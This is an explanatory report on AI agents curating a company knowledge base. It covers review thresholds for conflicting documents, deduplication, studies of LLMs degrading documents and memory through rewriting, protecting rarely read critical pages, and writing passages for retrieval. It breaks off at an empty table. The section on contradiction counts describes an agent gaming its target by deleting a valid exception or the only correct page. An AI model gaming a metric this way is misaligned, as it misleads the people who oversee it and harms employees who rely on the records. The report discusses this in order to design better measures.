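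Asking about every conflict would swamp the staff, and never asking would let costly mistakes through. A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, and let the loss be what the firm would suffer if the choice is wrong. The agent should ask when

(1 − p) × loss > cost of review

If the agent is 95% certain which document is right and a review costs €30, it should ask a person whenever a mistake would cost more than €30/0.05 = €600. An outdated link to the canteen menu would cost far less, so the agent can decide alone. A meal allowance that is €5 too high costs €1,000 after 200 meals, so a person should decide. If an error in the data-centre recovery procedure would cost €500,000, the agent would have to be more than 99.99% certain to act alone, so in practice it should always ask.

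The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability r, a review is worthwhile only when (r − p) × loss exceeds the cost of the review. With r at 0.98, the loss needed to justify a review rises from €600 to €1,000.

The rule also depends on an accurate value for p. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence but is right in only 80% of such cases. The threshold should then be €150, not €600, and the agent will settle every conflict with a possible loss between those amounts by itself when it shouldn't. A gap this large between confidence and accuracy is realistic. In a small synthetic test, the system in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* had an average gap of 24 percentage points, although ordinary search did worse, at 47 points.

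Some models express almost no doubt. Semnani and colleagues found that o3-mini rarely gave a score between 0.1 and 0.9. If an agent reports p as 1, the left side of the rule is zero, so the agent will never ask for help, however large the loss.

The firm should therefore estimate p from the agent's record. It can group past decisions by kind of conflict and reported confidence, then have people check a random sample from each group, including decisions that the agent made alone. Even if all 20 decisions in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The firm needs 59 correct decisions out of 59 to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

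Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose 200 conflicts a week pass the threshold, but staff can examine only 80 properly. If they rush through all 200 and accept whatever the agent suggests, they will be no more accurate than the agent. The firm would do better to rank the conflicts by (1 − p) × loss and send the top 80. For the rest, the agent can leave both documents in place with a note about the conflict. The proposal Knowledge Pull Requests similarly withholds conflicting changes until someone reviews them.

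### Why "fewer contradictions" is a poor target

An agent can reduce the number of contradictions, and so appear to make progress, without finding out which document is right. In the Zurich case, it could delete the Swiss exception, and employees there would lose €15 a meal. It could also replace every amount with "a reasonable allowance" or copy the wrong figure into all the documents. Each of these would remove the contradiction as completely as adding "except Switzerland" to the policy.

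The target also discourages corrections. If nine pages give the old VPN address and someone adds a page with the new one, the number of contradictions goes up. An agent with this target has an incentive to remove the only correct page.

The count also depends on the detector. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), an older tool, PolicyLint, found five contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies, all in the same policy. The language models in the study outperformed it, but the researchers had no reliable list of the real contradictions to measure against. A company that switches to a better detector may see its count jump even though no document has changed.

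Rewarding the agent only for finding contradictions can encourage it to flag too much. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can get a perfect hit rate by flagging every sentence in a document. They therefore also measure precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are inconsistent. Precision is also inadequate on its own, because a system can score 100% by reporting one obvious inconsistency and ignoring the rest.

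A better measure uses a sample of apparent contradictions for which people have already decided the right outcome, such as correcting a page, adding a date, or leaving both documents alone. The agent's score is the share of cases in which it reaches that outcome, so deleting a valid exception counts as a failure.

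## When should duplicates be merged, and what do merging and rewriting lose?

Many contradictions begin when someone copies text from one document into another. For example, someone pastes the expenses policy into a handbook for new staff, the finance team later corrects the meal allowance in the original, and the handbook still shows the old figure. Every copy needs the same correction, and often nobody knows how many copies exist.

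Merging the copies would solve this, but an agent can rarely merge pages without rewriting them, and the new page may lose an exception that only one of the originals contained.

### What duplicates cost

A retriever gives the answering model only a few passages, so copies can crowd out other documents. If it returns five passages and three come from versions of the expenses policy, only two are left for other documents. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) argues that this repetition also distracts the model.

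Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether copies help or harm answers. They asked language models short questions about invented events, so the answers had to come from the documents. Each model received up to five documents, any one of which was enough to answer the question. Extra copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, improved the answers by 17% to 47%.

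The models were fairly small and each question concerned a single fact, so larger models may gain less. Still, the result is a reason not to merge pages just because they overlap. The expenses policy, an FAQ and a completed sample form may all state the same allowance, and an assistant may answer better with all three than with one combined page.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured how much repetition specialist collections contain. The last column of the table shows how often a strong retriever's top ten results included all the evidence for questions that needed four facts. Any passage that stated a required fact counted as evidence for it.

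| Collection | Facts repeated in another passage | Average similarity of passages | All evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 8.8% | 66.4% |
| Patents | 49.7% | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| Company financial reports | 63.2% | 35.1% | 8.5% |
| US federal law | 25.1% | 40.7% | 5.0% |

Retrieval was worse in collections whose passages were more alike, but not consistently worse in collections that repeated more facts. The legal collection had the worst result, although it repeats fewer facts than the patents or financial reports. These results can't establish the cause, because the four collections differ in many ways and Cho and Lee did not test the same collection before and after removing duplicates. The pattern does suggest that much of the problem comes from passages that look alike but state different things, which merging can't fix.

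A company can reduce the repeated text a model reads without changing any documents. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a filter that removes identical passages just before the model reads them. It cut the text by 24% in a collection built to resemble company files, compared with 0.16% in clean research collections. In another test, the filter removed 72% of the text, and after human review the estimated share of materially different answers was below 5% for all four models, even allowing for sampling error. Schelpe's company makes such a filter, and he built the repetition into the test collections. The filter also misses copies that differ by a single character, and it does not stop stored copies from becoming inconsistent.

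### How software finds near-duplicates

Software finds exact copies by computing a hash for each document, a short code derived from the whole text, and looking for equal codes. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so near-duplicates need another method. The standard one combines shingles with a technique called MinHash, and Schelpe traces it to work that Broder published in 1997.

Shingles are overlapping runs of words. With three-word shingles, "staff may claim meal costs" gives "staff may claim", "may claim meal" and "claim meal costs". The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

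J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 if both documents have the same shingles and 0 if they have none in common.

Comparing full sets of shingles for the example firm's 50 million pairs would be slow, so MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps the lowest number in each document. Across any two documents, every shingle is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the documents' lowest numbers match if and only if that shingle occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, the share of each document's 100 numbers that match estimates the similarity. At a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

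To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the software cuts each list into b bands of r numbers. It compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. At similarity s, a particular band matches with probability s^r, and all b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the software compares the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table shows the result for 20 bands of 5 numbers.

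| Similarity | Chance of comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

If nearly all of the example firm's 50 million pairs had a similarity of 0.1, the software would compare only about 10,000 of them. Adding numbers to each band makes the filter stricter, and adding bands makes it looser.

Copies become harder to find as people edit them separately. The software always finds an unedited copy, but if years of separate edits have reduced the similarity to 0.5, it will miss the pair more than half the time. It may also miss a page that someone has reworded, because the two versions share few shingles.

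### Two policies that are 98% alike

Suppose the example firm has two 300-word policies for the product whose warranty differs between two countries, one for each country. The texts are identical except that the warranty is 24 months in one and 12 in the other, and only the page titles name the country. If no shingle repeats, each text has 298 three-word shingles, three of which contain the number. The policies share 295 of 301 different shingles, so their similarity is 0.98. An agent that merges everything above 0.95 would keep only one of the numbers and give customers in one country the wrong warranty.

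A higher threshold wouldn't help, because two true duplicates would also score 0.98 if someone had corrected a typo in one of them. The agent has to look at what differs, however small the difference.

Many search systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can find paraphrases, but they struggle with the warranty problem too. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested them on facts with nearly identical wording but different values, such as the doses at which one drug blocks two different proteins. The right fact came first only 20% of the time, no better than choosing randomly among the similar candidates. Looking up the exact subject and property found the right fact every time. Zahn and Chana built these facts to be confusing, so ordinary documents should cause fewer errors. To use a similar lookup, a curation agent could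 store the product, country and warranty period as separate fields, and not merge pages automatically if any field differs.

Similar pages can be related in several ways, and only some of them call for a merge.

| Relation | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same VPN guide in two folders | Keep one page and redirect the other address to it |
| Version | Last year's expenses policy and this year's | Mark the old one as superseded and keep it for questions about the past |
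| Legitimate variant | Warranty policies for two countries | Keep both and link them, or list both periods on one page |
| Same fact for different readers | The expenses policy and a list of common questions | Keep both, and take the allowance from one source |

Linking is usually safer than merging when different people approve the pages, because the rule on one page may change without the other. The agent should also link the pages if it can't find out why they differ. Some exact copies are deliberate, such as a copy of the data-centre recovery procedure kept outside the firm's network because staff will need it when the network is down.

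### What happens when a model keeps rewriting a document?

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long series of edits. The test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation.

The test uses pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then in a new session merges the files back into date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, and nobody corrects errors along the way.

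A program written for each field then breaks the original and the final document into parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including an LLM judge, agreed only moderately with these scores.

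| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

These three models lost an average of about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. About 80% of the loss came from round trips that each lost at least 10 points, while others left the document almost intact. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it incorrectly. Reviewers may find these errors harder to spot than deletions because a wrong number leaves no gap in the text.

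Splitting and merging were among the hardest operations in tests by Laban and colleagues. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from its input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. A curation agent should therefore work on short sections and receive only the pages it needs.

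The 25% figure doesn't predict the loss from a single merge, because few agents restructure the same page 20 times and the best three models lost only 3 to 6 points in the first two interactions. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the method as a controlled evaluation. But models did better on program code than on ordinary prose, so a company's policies and guides are not an easy case.

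Newer models will probably score higher. GPT-4o finished at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, reached 71.5. No one appears to have published results for models released since the study.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Other studies examine agent memory, the notes that an agent writes for use in later tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways these notes deteriorate. "Brevity bias" is the tendency of repeated optimisation to produce short, generic instructions. "Context collapse" is a sudden loss of detail when a model rewrites all its notes at once.

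In one case study, an agent with 18,282 tokens of notes completed 66.7% of a set of simulated office and app tasks. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without any notes. This single example from one memory system shows that a rewrite can cause such a loss, but not how often that happens.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied the damage that builds up as a model repeatedly rewrites its notes. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes. The model turned the solutions into general lessons and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles when it used the lessons.

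The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs still fell 20 points, from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

The researchers also let newer models manage their own notes through a coding agent.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | After 400 steps |
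|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them.

Notes make a prompt longer, and a long prompt can itself confuse a model. To test whether length caused the decline, Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded the prompts with other puzzles, without solutions. Going from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.4. Neither drop was statistically significant, so length explains little of the decline.

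These findings apply most directly to an LLM wiki, where an agent keeps revising its own pages, and less well to a policy that people wrote. The agents in the study were drawing general lessons from examples, whereas a merge shouldn't generalise anything. The scores also measure success on puzzles, which is a poor guide to how many statements survived.

In a study of memory, Zahn and Chana gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long simulated conversation containing 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, and counted how many survived repeated summarising. 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model kept working without any sign that rules were missing. The summaries were far shorter than most merged pages would be, so a company should expect smaller losses. But an agent that merges policies can lose rules in the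 same way, by replacing an unusual local rule with the common one.

### Losing less

An agent can change a few lines instead of rewriting the page. Agentic Context Engineering, a method from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, stores notes as numbered entries. The model generates small changes, and ordinary code merges them. The method improved results on agent tasks by 10.6% on average, although other parts of its design contributed. However, when Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested seven memory systems, including this one, each declined from its best result in at least one setting.

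Giving a model editing tools may not be enough to make its edits smaller. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without them. The models usually wrote out the files instead of changing them with code. A company should therefore enforce the limit in software, for example by rejecting any edit that changes text outside the lines named in the proposal.

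Another option is to add new text and link it to the old. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared several rules for updating notes, using GPT-5.4 on their puzzles.

| What the agent could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples | 76.6% |

The gap between the first two rows could be chance, since repeat runs of the first had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The larger gaps suggest that rewriting does more harm than deleting whole entries. However, an agent that can't see its old notes keeps repeating them. In one version of the test, it wrote nearly five times as many entries as one that could, so a knowledge base run this way would fill up with duplicates.

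The last row is a reason to keep the originals. If the agent rebuilds a merged page from the unedited originals each time, an error in one rewrite doesn't carry over to the next. The originals also record who wrote what, which a merged page can easily lose. They should be excluded from ordinary search, or readers will find the duplicates again.

Finally, the company can check whether the merged page keeps every claim from the originals. Cho and Lee's method of tracking repeated facts could match the claims. It uses embeddings to collect possible matches, then asks a language model whether two statements mean the same thing. Code should compare numbers, dates and names, because a language model may treat "12 months" and "24 months" as equivalent. Severe errors were infrequent in DELEGATE-52, so checking every merge is safer than checking a small sample.

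### Duplicates removed and claims retained

Suppose software finds 100 pairs of similar pages at the example firm, of which 60 are copies and 40 are country variants like the warranty policies. An agent with a target for removing duplicates will merge all 100 pairs, while a careful agent will merge the 60 copies and link the variants. The careful agent will look worse on a simple duplicate count, because the 40 linked pairs will still be counted as duplicates.

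The firm should also measure claim retention, the share of distinct, valid claims in the originals that remain after the merge. Each claim must include its scope, such as the country where a warranty applies. If every page has 30 claims and the variants differ in one, each pair of copies has 30 distinct claims and each pair of variants has 31, for a total of 3,040.

| Agent | Pages removed | Claims retained | Claims lost |
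|---|---|---|---|
| Merges all 100 pairs | 100 | 98.7% | 40 |
| Merges copies, links variants | 60 | 100% | 0 |

The first agent has deleted the correct warranty period for one country in each of the 40 variant pairs, yet its 98.7% looks excellent. The percentage makes the loss hard to see, as the similarity score did. The firm should therefore count lost claims and credit a merge only if every valid claim survives or the document owner has agreed to its removal. Under this rule, both agents get credit for 60 merges, and the first has 40 harmful ones to reverse.

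The agent shouldn't get credit for removing duplicates it created, or for keeping claims known to be false. It could still do well on both measures by pasting the originals into one very long page, so the firm also needs to test whether readers can find the answer there.

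## How can rarely read but critical documents be protected?

An agent can safely archive most pages that nobody seems to read, but a few are critical even though they are seldom needed. In most years, for example, the data-centre recovery procedure gets about as few views as an old canteen menu.

### Ranking, reviewing and archiving by use

Search systems that learn from clicks rank frequently opened pages higher, and people may also use page popularity to choose what to review. Slite's *Knowledge base maintenance* (2026) recommends setting priorities by "usage × age × importance". It puts popular pages first, starting with those flagged as outdated, then those whose verification has expired, then those never verified. Pages without an owner follow, and pages that nobody views come last, as candidates for archiving. Slite exempts policies, security documents and onboarding material, which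 staff should review on a fixed schedule, but a recovery procedure gets this protection only if someone adds it to that schedule.

Other rules archive pages automatically. Atlassian, which makes the wiki software Confluence, suggests a monthly rule that archives pages nobody has updated or viewed for six months and emails each owner a link to restore them. Earlier rules could check only when someone created or last updated a page. Avinoam (2024), in *Now Available*, announced that rules could also check when someone last viewed it, a feature many customers had requested.

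Small differences in the wording of an archiving rule matter. In a comment on Avinoam's post, someone whose company sells an archiving app lists conditions that its customers use. One archives a page if nobody has updated it *and* nobody has viewed it for a set time, while another requires only one of the two. Under the "or" version, a correct recovery procedure that has needed no edits for two years is archived even if an engineer read it yesterday. The commenter also suggests a "no-archive" label that exempts a page from the rule.

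The date of the last view can be an unreliable sign that a page is inactive. According to Atlassian's bug report *Non-view events (moves, label updates, others) prevent Confluence Automation from detecting pages*, moving a page or changing its labels can stop the software from treating it as inactive. A curation agent that relabels pages could therefore accidentally keep useless ones out of the archive.

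In SharePoint, similar rules apply to whole sites. Microsoft's *Manage site lifecycle policies* lists page views, edits, chat messages and incoming email as activity. A recovery procedure is therefore fairly safe on the IT team's busy site, but not on a site of its own. Owners of an inactive site receive a notice each month for three months. Microsoft's *Manage inactive sites using Site lifecycle management* explains that if nobody responds, administrators can have the site made read-only and archived 3 to 12 months later. Since November 2024, these policies have also covered inactive sites that have no owner.

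Universities have such rules too. The University of Baltimore's *SharePoint Lifecyle Management Policies* makes a site read-only after three months of unanswered notices, and its rule for inactive sites starts in July 2026. Texas A&M University's *SharePoint Site Lifecycle Management* sets a stricter schedule, with a warning after 90 days, read-only status after 180, and archiving or deletion after 365.

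Archiving is reversible, but perhaps not quickly enough for a critical document. Microsoft says users can't search the content of an archived SharePoint site. According to its guidance for developers, opening an archived file can take up to 24 hours unless it was archived within the past week. That delay is a minor nuisance if the file is an old project plan, but it could prolong a failure by a day if the file is the recovery procedure.

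### How low use leads to lower use

These practices can reinforce one another:

1. Few people open the recovery procedure, so a search for "data centre" lists it in tenth place.
2. Few searchers look that far down, so it gets even fewer clicks.
3. Staff review pages in order of traffic and never get to it.
4. Its verification expires, and the search system moves it further down. Slite's own search assistant does this to outdated documents.
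5. After a year without a view, a rule archives it. Ordinary searches no longer find it, so it can't attract the views that would have saved it.

Each step is sensible on its own. Slite doesn't report how often its order of work leads to the loss of a page that someone later needs, so the size of the problem is unclear. The date tests by Fang and colleagues measured one part of it, showing that a correct page that needs no edits can fall in the rankings behind newer-looking ones.

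One common way to weaken such a loop is position-bias adjustment, which corrects for the fact that readers look at high results more often. Suppose 80% of searchers look at the first result and 5% look at the tenth. A page in first place with 40 clicks gets an adjusted count of 40/0.80 = 50, while a page in tenth place with 3 clicks gets 3/0.05 = 60, so the lower page may be more useful. The firm can estimate how often people look at each position by swapping results in a small random share of searches. The adjusted counts are unstable because a single accidental click in tenth place counts as 20. The adjustment also doesn't help a page with no clicks, whose count stays at zero.

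Exploration helps with pages that have no recorded views. The system occasionally puts a low-ranked page near the top of the search results to see whether people open it, which means some searchers see a worse result.

Both methods correct for how visible a page was, but neither can detect a need that hasn't arisen yet. In a month when the data centre works, people searching for "data centre" may want its address or the visitor rules. If the system shows them the recovery procedure 100 times and nobody clicks, it will infer that people don't want the page. That is correct for those 100 searches, but they can't be used to predict whether people will need the page when the servers fail.

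### What a rarely read page is worth

A better estimate multiplies how often people need a document by how much it saves them each time.

| Document | Uses a year | Saving per use | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses policy | 4,000 | €5 | €20,000 |
| Recovery procedure | 0.5 | €400,000 | €200,000 |

The recovery procedure is worth ten times as much as the expenses policy, although staff read the policy 8,000 times as often. The saving is the difference between having the procedure and not having it, so it would be smaller if experienced engineers could restart the systems from memory. The saving is also a guess, but the procedure would still be worth as much as the policy if it saved only €40,000 each time, or if the firm needed it only once in 20 years.

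Whether Slite's formula ranks the two pages correctly depends on the units. If the firm rates importance from 1 to 5 and both pages are equally old, the formula wrongly ranks the policy first, with a score of 4,000 × 1 = 4,000 against 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the procedure. If the firm counts actual views instead of expected needs, the procedure scores zero in most years, whatever its importance. The formula works if usage means expected needs per year, importance means the money lost when the page fails, and age is replaced by the chance that the page is now wrong. If each page has a 10% chance of error, and an error wipes out the whole saving, the expected yearly loss is €20,000 for the procedure and €2,000 for the policy.

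The same figures show what an archive rule would do. If major failures happen at random, on average 0.5 times a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−0.5T), or 61% for one year. The average time before the first gap of T years without a failure is (e^(0.5T) − 1)/0.5 years. The table assumes that people open the procedure only during a failure.

| Archive after | Chance that the next failure comes later than this | Average time until the rule archives the procedure |
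|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 7 months |
| 12 months | 61% | 16 months |
| 2 years | 37% | 3.4 years |
| 5 years | 8% | 22 years |

With a twelve-month rule, the procedure would therefore be in the archive in 61% of failures, even if staff restored it after each one. If an archived procedure is no help, the rule costs about €121,000 a year. The cost would be lower if auditors or new employees also open the page, or if someone can restore it within minutes. A longer limit reduces the risk, but a five-year limit also keeps every useless page for five years.

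### The lost recipe for a warhead material

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an expensive case of lost knowledge. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead. The programme needed a classified material called Fogbank, which factories had last made in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the production facilities.

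NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute for Fogbank, but it carried out each part badly. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when money went to other programmes. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

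In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

That total overstates the cost of the missing documents. GAO blames NNSA's failure to carry out its own plan, and notes that the factory's delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The $22 million spent on production problems is closer to the cost of the lost knowledge, but it doesn't separate the cost of missing records from that of missing skill.

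Better records might not have been enough. The new team eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity left over from an early purification step. Modern methods removed more of it, which made the product worse. The original makers had never documented or controlled the impurity, apparently because they didn't know it mattered.

The lesson of the Fogbank case for the example firm is that a written procedure may leave out things its author did without thinking. An earlier NNSA review, of the W87 warhead programme, had recommended demonstrating processes "early and often" and warned that people are often wrong to assume they can do something again because they did it before. No tidy-up rule deleted the Fogbank records, so the case doesn't measure the harm such rules do.

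### Finding out which documents are critical

The easiest method is to ask document owners to label their critical pages. Owners know what the pages are for, but they have a reason to exaggerate, because a label protects their work from an archive rule and has no downside for them. Slite reports a similar problem with verification, where people chose "verify forever" to silence the reminders and the pages went out of date while still marked with a green tick. Microsoft's rule could lead to the same behaviour, since an owner who clicks "Certify site" exempts the site from activity checks for a year.

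The "critical" label becomes less useful as more documents carry it. Suppose owners at the example firm label 6,000 documents as critical, including all 200 that really are. If staff can check 400 labelled documents a year and choose them at random, they will reach only about 13 of the 200. The firm could limit each department to a fixed number of labels, but IT may have far more critical documents than marketing. It would be fairer to require owners to write down who would need the document, in what situation, and what would happen without it. Labels should expire unless owners renew them, but an expired label should lead to a review and never directly to archiving, so that a document doesn't lose its protection when its owner leaves.

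The firm can also list its legal duties and the services it must keep running, such as payroll and customer orders, and record which documents each one depends on. An agent can do much of this by following links from alerts, contracts and process descriptions. This method finds important pages whose owners have left, but it misses any dependence that nobody recorded, such as an engineer's habit of looking up a setting in an old project page. It can also mark too many documents as critical, because almost every page is connected to some important process if the agent follows enough links. The firm should therefore check whether each linked process would stop without the document.

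In an incident scenario, staff imagine a failure, such as the data centre losing power or the only payroll specialist falling ill, and list what they would need. The agent then checks whether each item exists, has an owner and opens without the systems that have failed. Unlike labels, which can only be applied to existing documents, scenarios can reveal missing ones. But people tend to imagine failures like the last one, and an agent that writes scenarios from old incident tickets will have the same weakness. Talking through a scenario also can't show that the instructions work.

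These methods miss different documents, so the firm should protect any document that at least one of them identifies, then remove weak candidates from the protected set by hand. The agent may propose a label but shouldn't be able to remove one, for the same reason that it shouldn't shorten a guide's list of required facts.

### Drills

In a drill, someone has to find and follow the procedure. The example firm could choose an engineer who didn't write it, describe only the symptoms ("the servers won't restart after a power cut"), and block access to the office network. The engineer works on a test copy of the systems. An observer records how long the engineer takes to find the right page, where they get stuck, and which other documents or people they consult. The drill may show that a document nobody had labelled critical, such as a list of emergency phone numbers, is critical too.

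A simple estimate shows how much this could be worth. Suppose changes to the firm's systems break the procedure once a year on average, and staff repair it only after a real failure. When the next failure comes, the chance that it works is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. Now suppose that a yearly drill finds and fixes every fault. The chance is 100% just after a drill and then drifts back towards one third, with a yearly average of

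1/3 + 2/3 · (1 − e^(−1.5))/1.5 ≈ 68%

The increase of about 35 percentage points is worth roughly €69,000 a year, assuming a broken procedure saves nothing. A drill that costs less than this pays for itself. The benefit would be smaller if the drill missed faults.

Drills can miss faults. An experienced engineer may supply a missing step without noticing. If the firm announces the drill a week ahead, someone may update the page just for it. A test copy may restart cleanly when the real systems would not. The firm should vary the people and the starting problem, and record visits during drills separately so that they aren't counted as ordinary demand.

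An AI agent could run a cheaper drill every month by starting from the symptoms, searching for the procedure and trying the steps on an isolated copy. But it may use general technical knowledge to get past a gap in the procedure that would stop a tired employee. The agent should therefore flag in its log every action that isn't in the procedure, and the firm should treat each one as a possible missing step even if the restart succeeded. Employees should still run the drill themselves occasionally, because practice also preserves skills like those the Fogbank team had to relearn.

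### The case for removing documents

Keeping everything would also do harm, because dead pages crowd search results much as duplicates do. In one audit that Slite describes, over 90% of more than 200 articles were unverified or outdated. Atlassian's feature request *Ability to automate Space Archival based on Space activity* explains that administrators want old sections of Confluence out of the search index so that people stop finding them. Even users who want automatic archiving want exceptions. In *Help building an archiving automation rule*, erica.bogosian (2025) asked other users for help with a one-year rule that would exclude sections where pages should stay.

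Having staff glance at unread documents before archiving them costs little compared with the possible loss. Suppose 3,000 of the example firm's documents had no views in a year. At two minutes each, staff would need 100 hours to check their titles and purposes, which would cost about €5,000 at €50 an hour. Under the twelve-month rule, the firm would lose 24 times as much each year on the recovery procedure alone. The agent can shorten the job by grouping obvious cases, such as old menus and meeting invitations, and showing staff the pages that contain instructions, contacts or commitments.

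False confidence in a document is a better reason to remove it than clutter. Staff may spend hours following an untested recovery procedure when they should have called the equipment supplier, or damage the systems with an obsolete command. Suppose a working procedure saves €400,000 and a broken one costs an extra €100,000. Keeping the procedure is then worthwhile only if it works more than 20% of the time. Without drills, the procedure in the earlier estimate works a third of the time, which justifies keeping it, but not by a wide margin. The agent can reduce the risk by putting the latest drill result at the top of the page, for example "failed at step 12 in March, call the supplier before continuing".

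## Should documents be written for people or for retrieval systems?

A warning at the top of a recovery procedure helps an engineer who opens the page, but an AI assistant may never receive it because a retriever passes on pieces of documents rather than whole pages. If someone asks about step 12, the assistant may get only the passage containing that step.

### What happens to a paragraph outside its page

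Many retrieval systems split documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, and the retriever returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that one list of numbers for a whole document works badly because the main themes obscure specific facts, such as a port number in a long guide.

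Most systems convert each passage without looking at the rest of the document. As *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026) points out, this can lose definitions and whatever an earlier sentence had established. Suppose the VPN guide lists the steps for connecting from home, followed by a section headed "From abroad" with this paragraph:

> As above, except for contractors, who must first ask the IT team for approval.

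Someone reading down the page understands this immediately, but the paragraph doesn't contain the words "VPN", "connect" or "abroad", so a search for "Can contractors use the VPN abroad?" may miss it. If the search returns only the steps for connecting from home, the assistant will tell a contractor to go ahead without approval. Even if the retriever finds the paragraph, the model can't determine what "above" refers to. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) found that even leading embedding models struggled when a passage depended on the rest of its document.

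A self-contained version supplies the missing information:

> To connect to the firm's VPN from abroad, employees open the VPN app, enter the login server's address and approve the login on their phone. Contractors must first ask the IT team for approval, then follow the same steps.

This takes 39 words instead of 14. Eight such paragraphs would add 200 words to the guide, or about a minute's reading. More importantly, people skim repeated text and may miss the one sentence that differs. The steps also appear in two places, so someone has to update both when the steps change.

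A 23-word version avoids most of this:

> To connect to the VPN from abroad, follow the steps in "Connecting from home". Contractors must first ask the IT team for approval.

The retriever can find this paragraph, and the exception is clear without any other text. The assistant needs a second passage only for the steps.

### Which changes help retrieval?

Many tests of document preparation change several things at once. Adding any text to a passage also changes its embedding, the list of numbers used to retrieve it, so a better result may not come from the text's meaning. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) controlled for this by adding headings from unrelated documents to some passages. It also kept the average length of fixed-length passages and sections nearly the same.

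The tests used 200 Wikipedia articles with 951 questions written by a language model, and 1,585 research papers with 4,303 questions from real readers. The table shows scores out of 100 for bge-large, the stronger of two embedding models. A higher score means the top ten results contained more of the relevant text and ranked it higher.

| What the retriever searched | Wikipedia | Research papers |
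|---|---|---|
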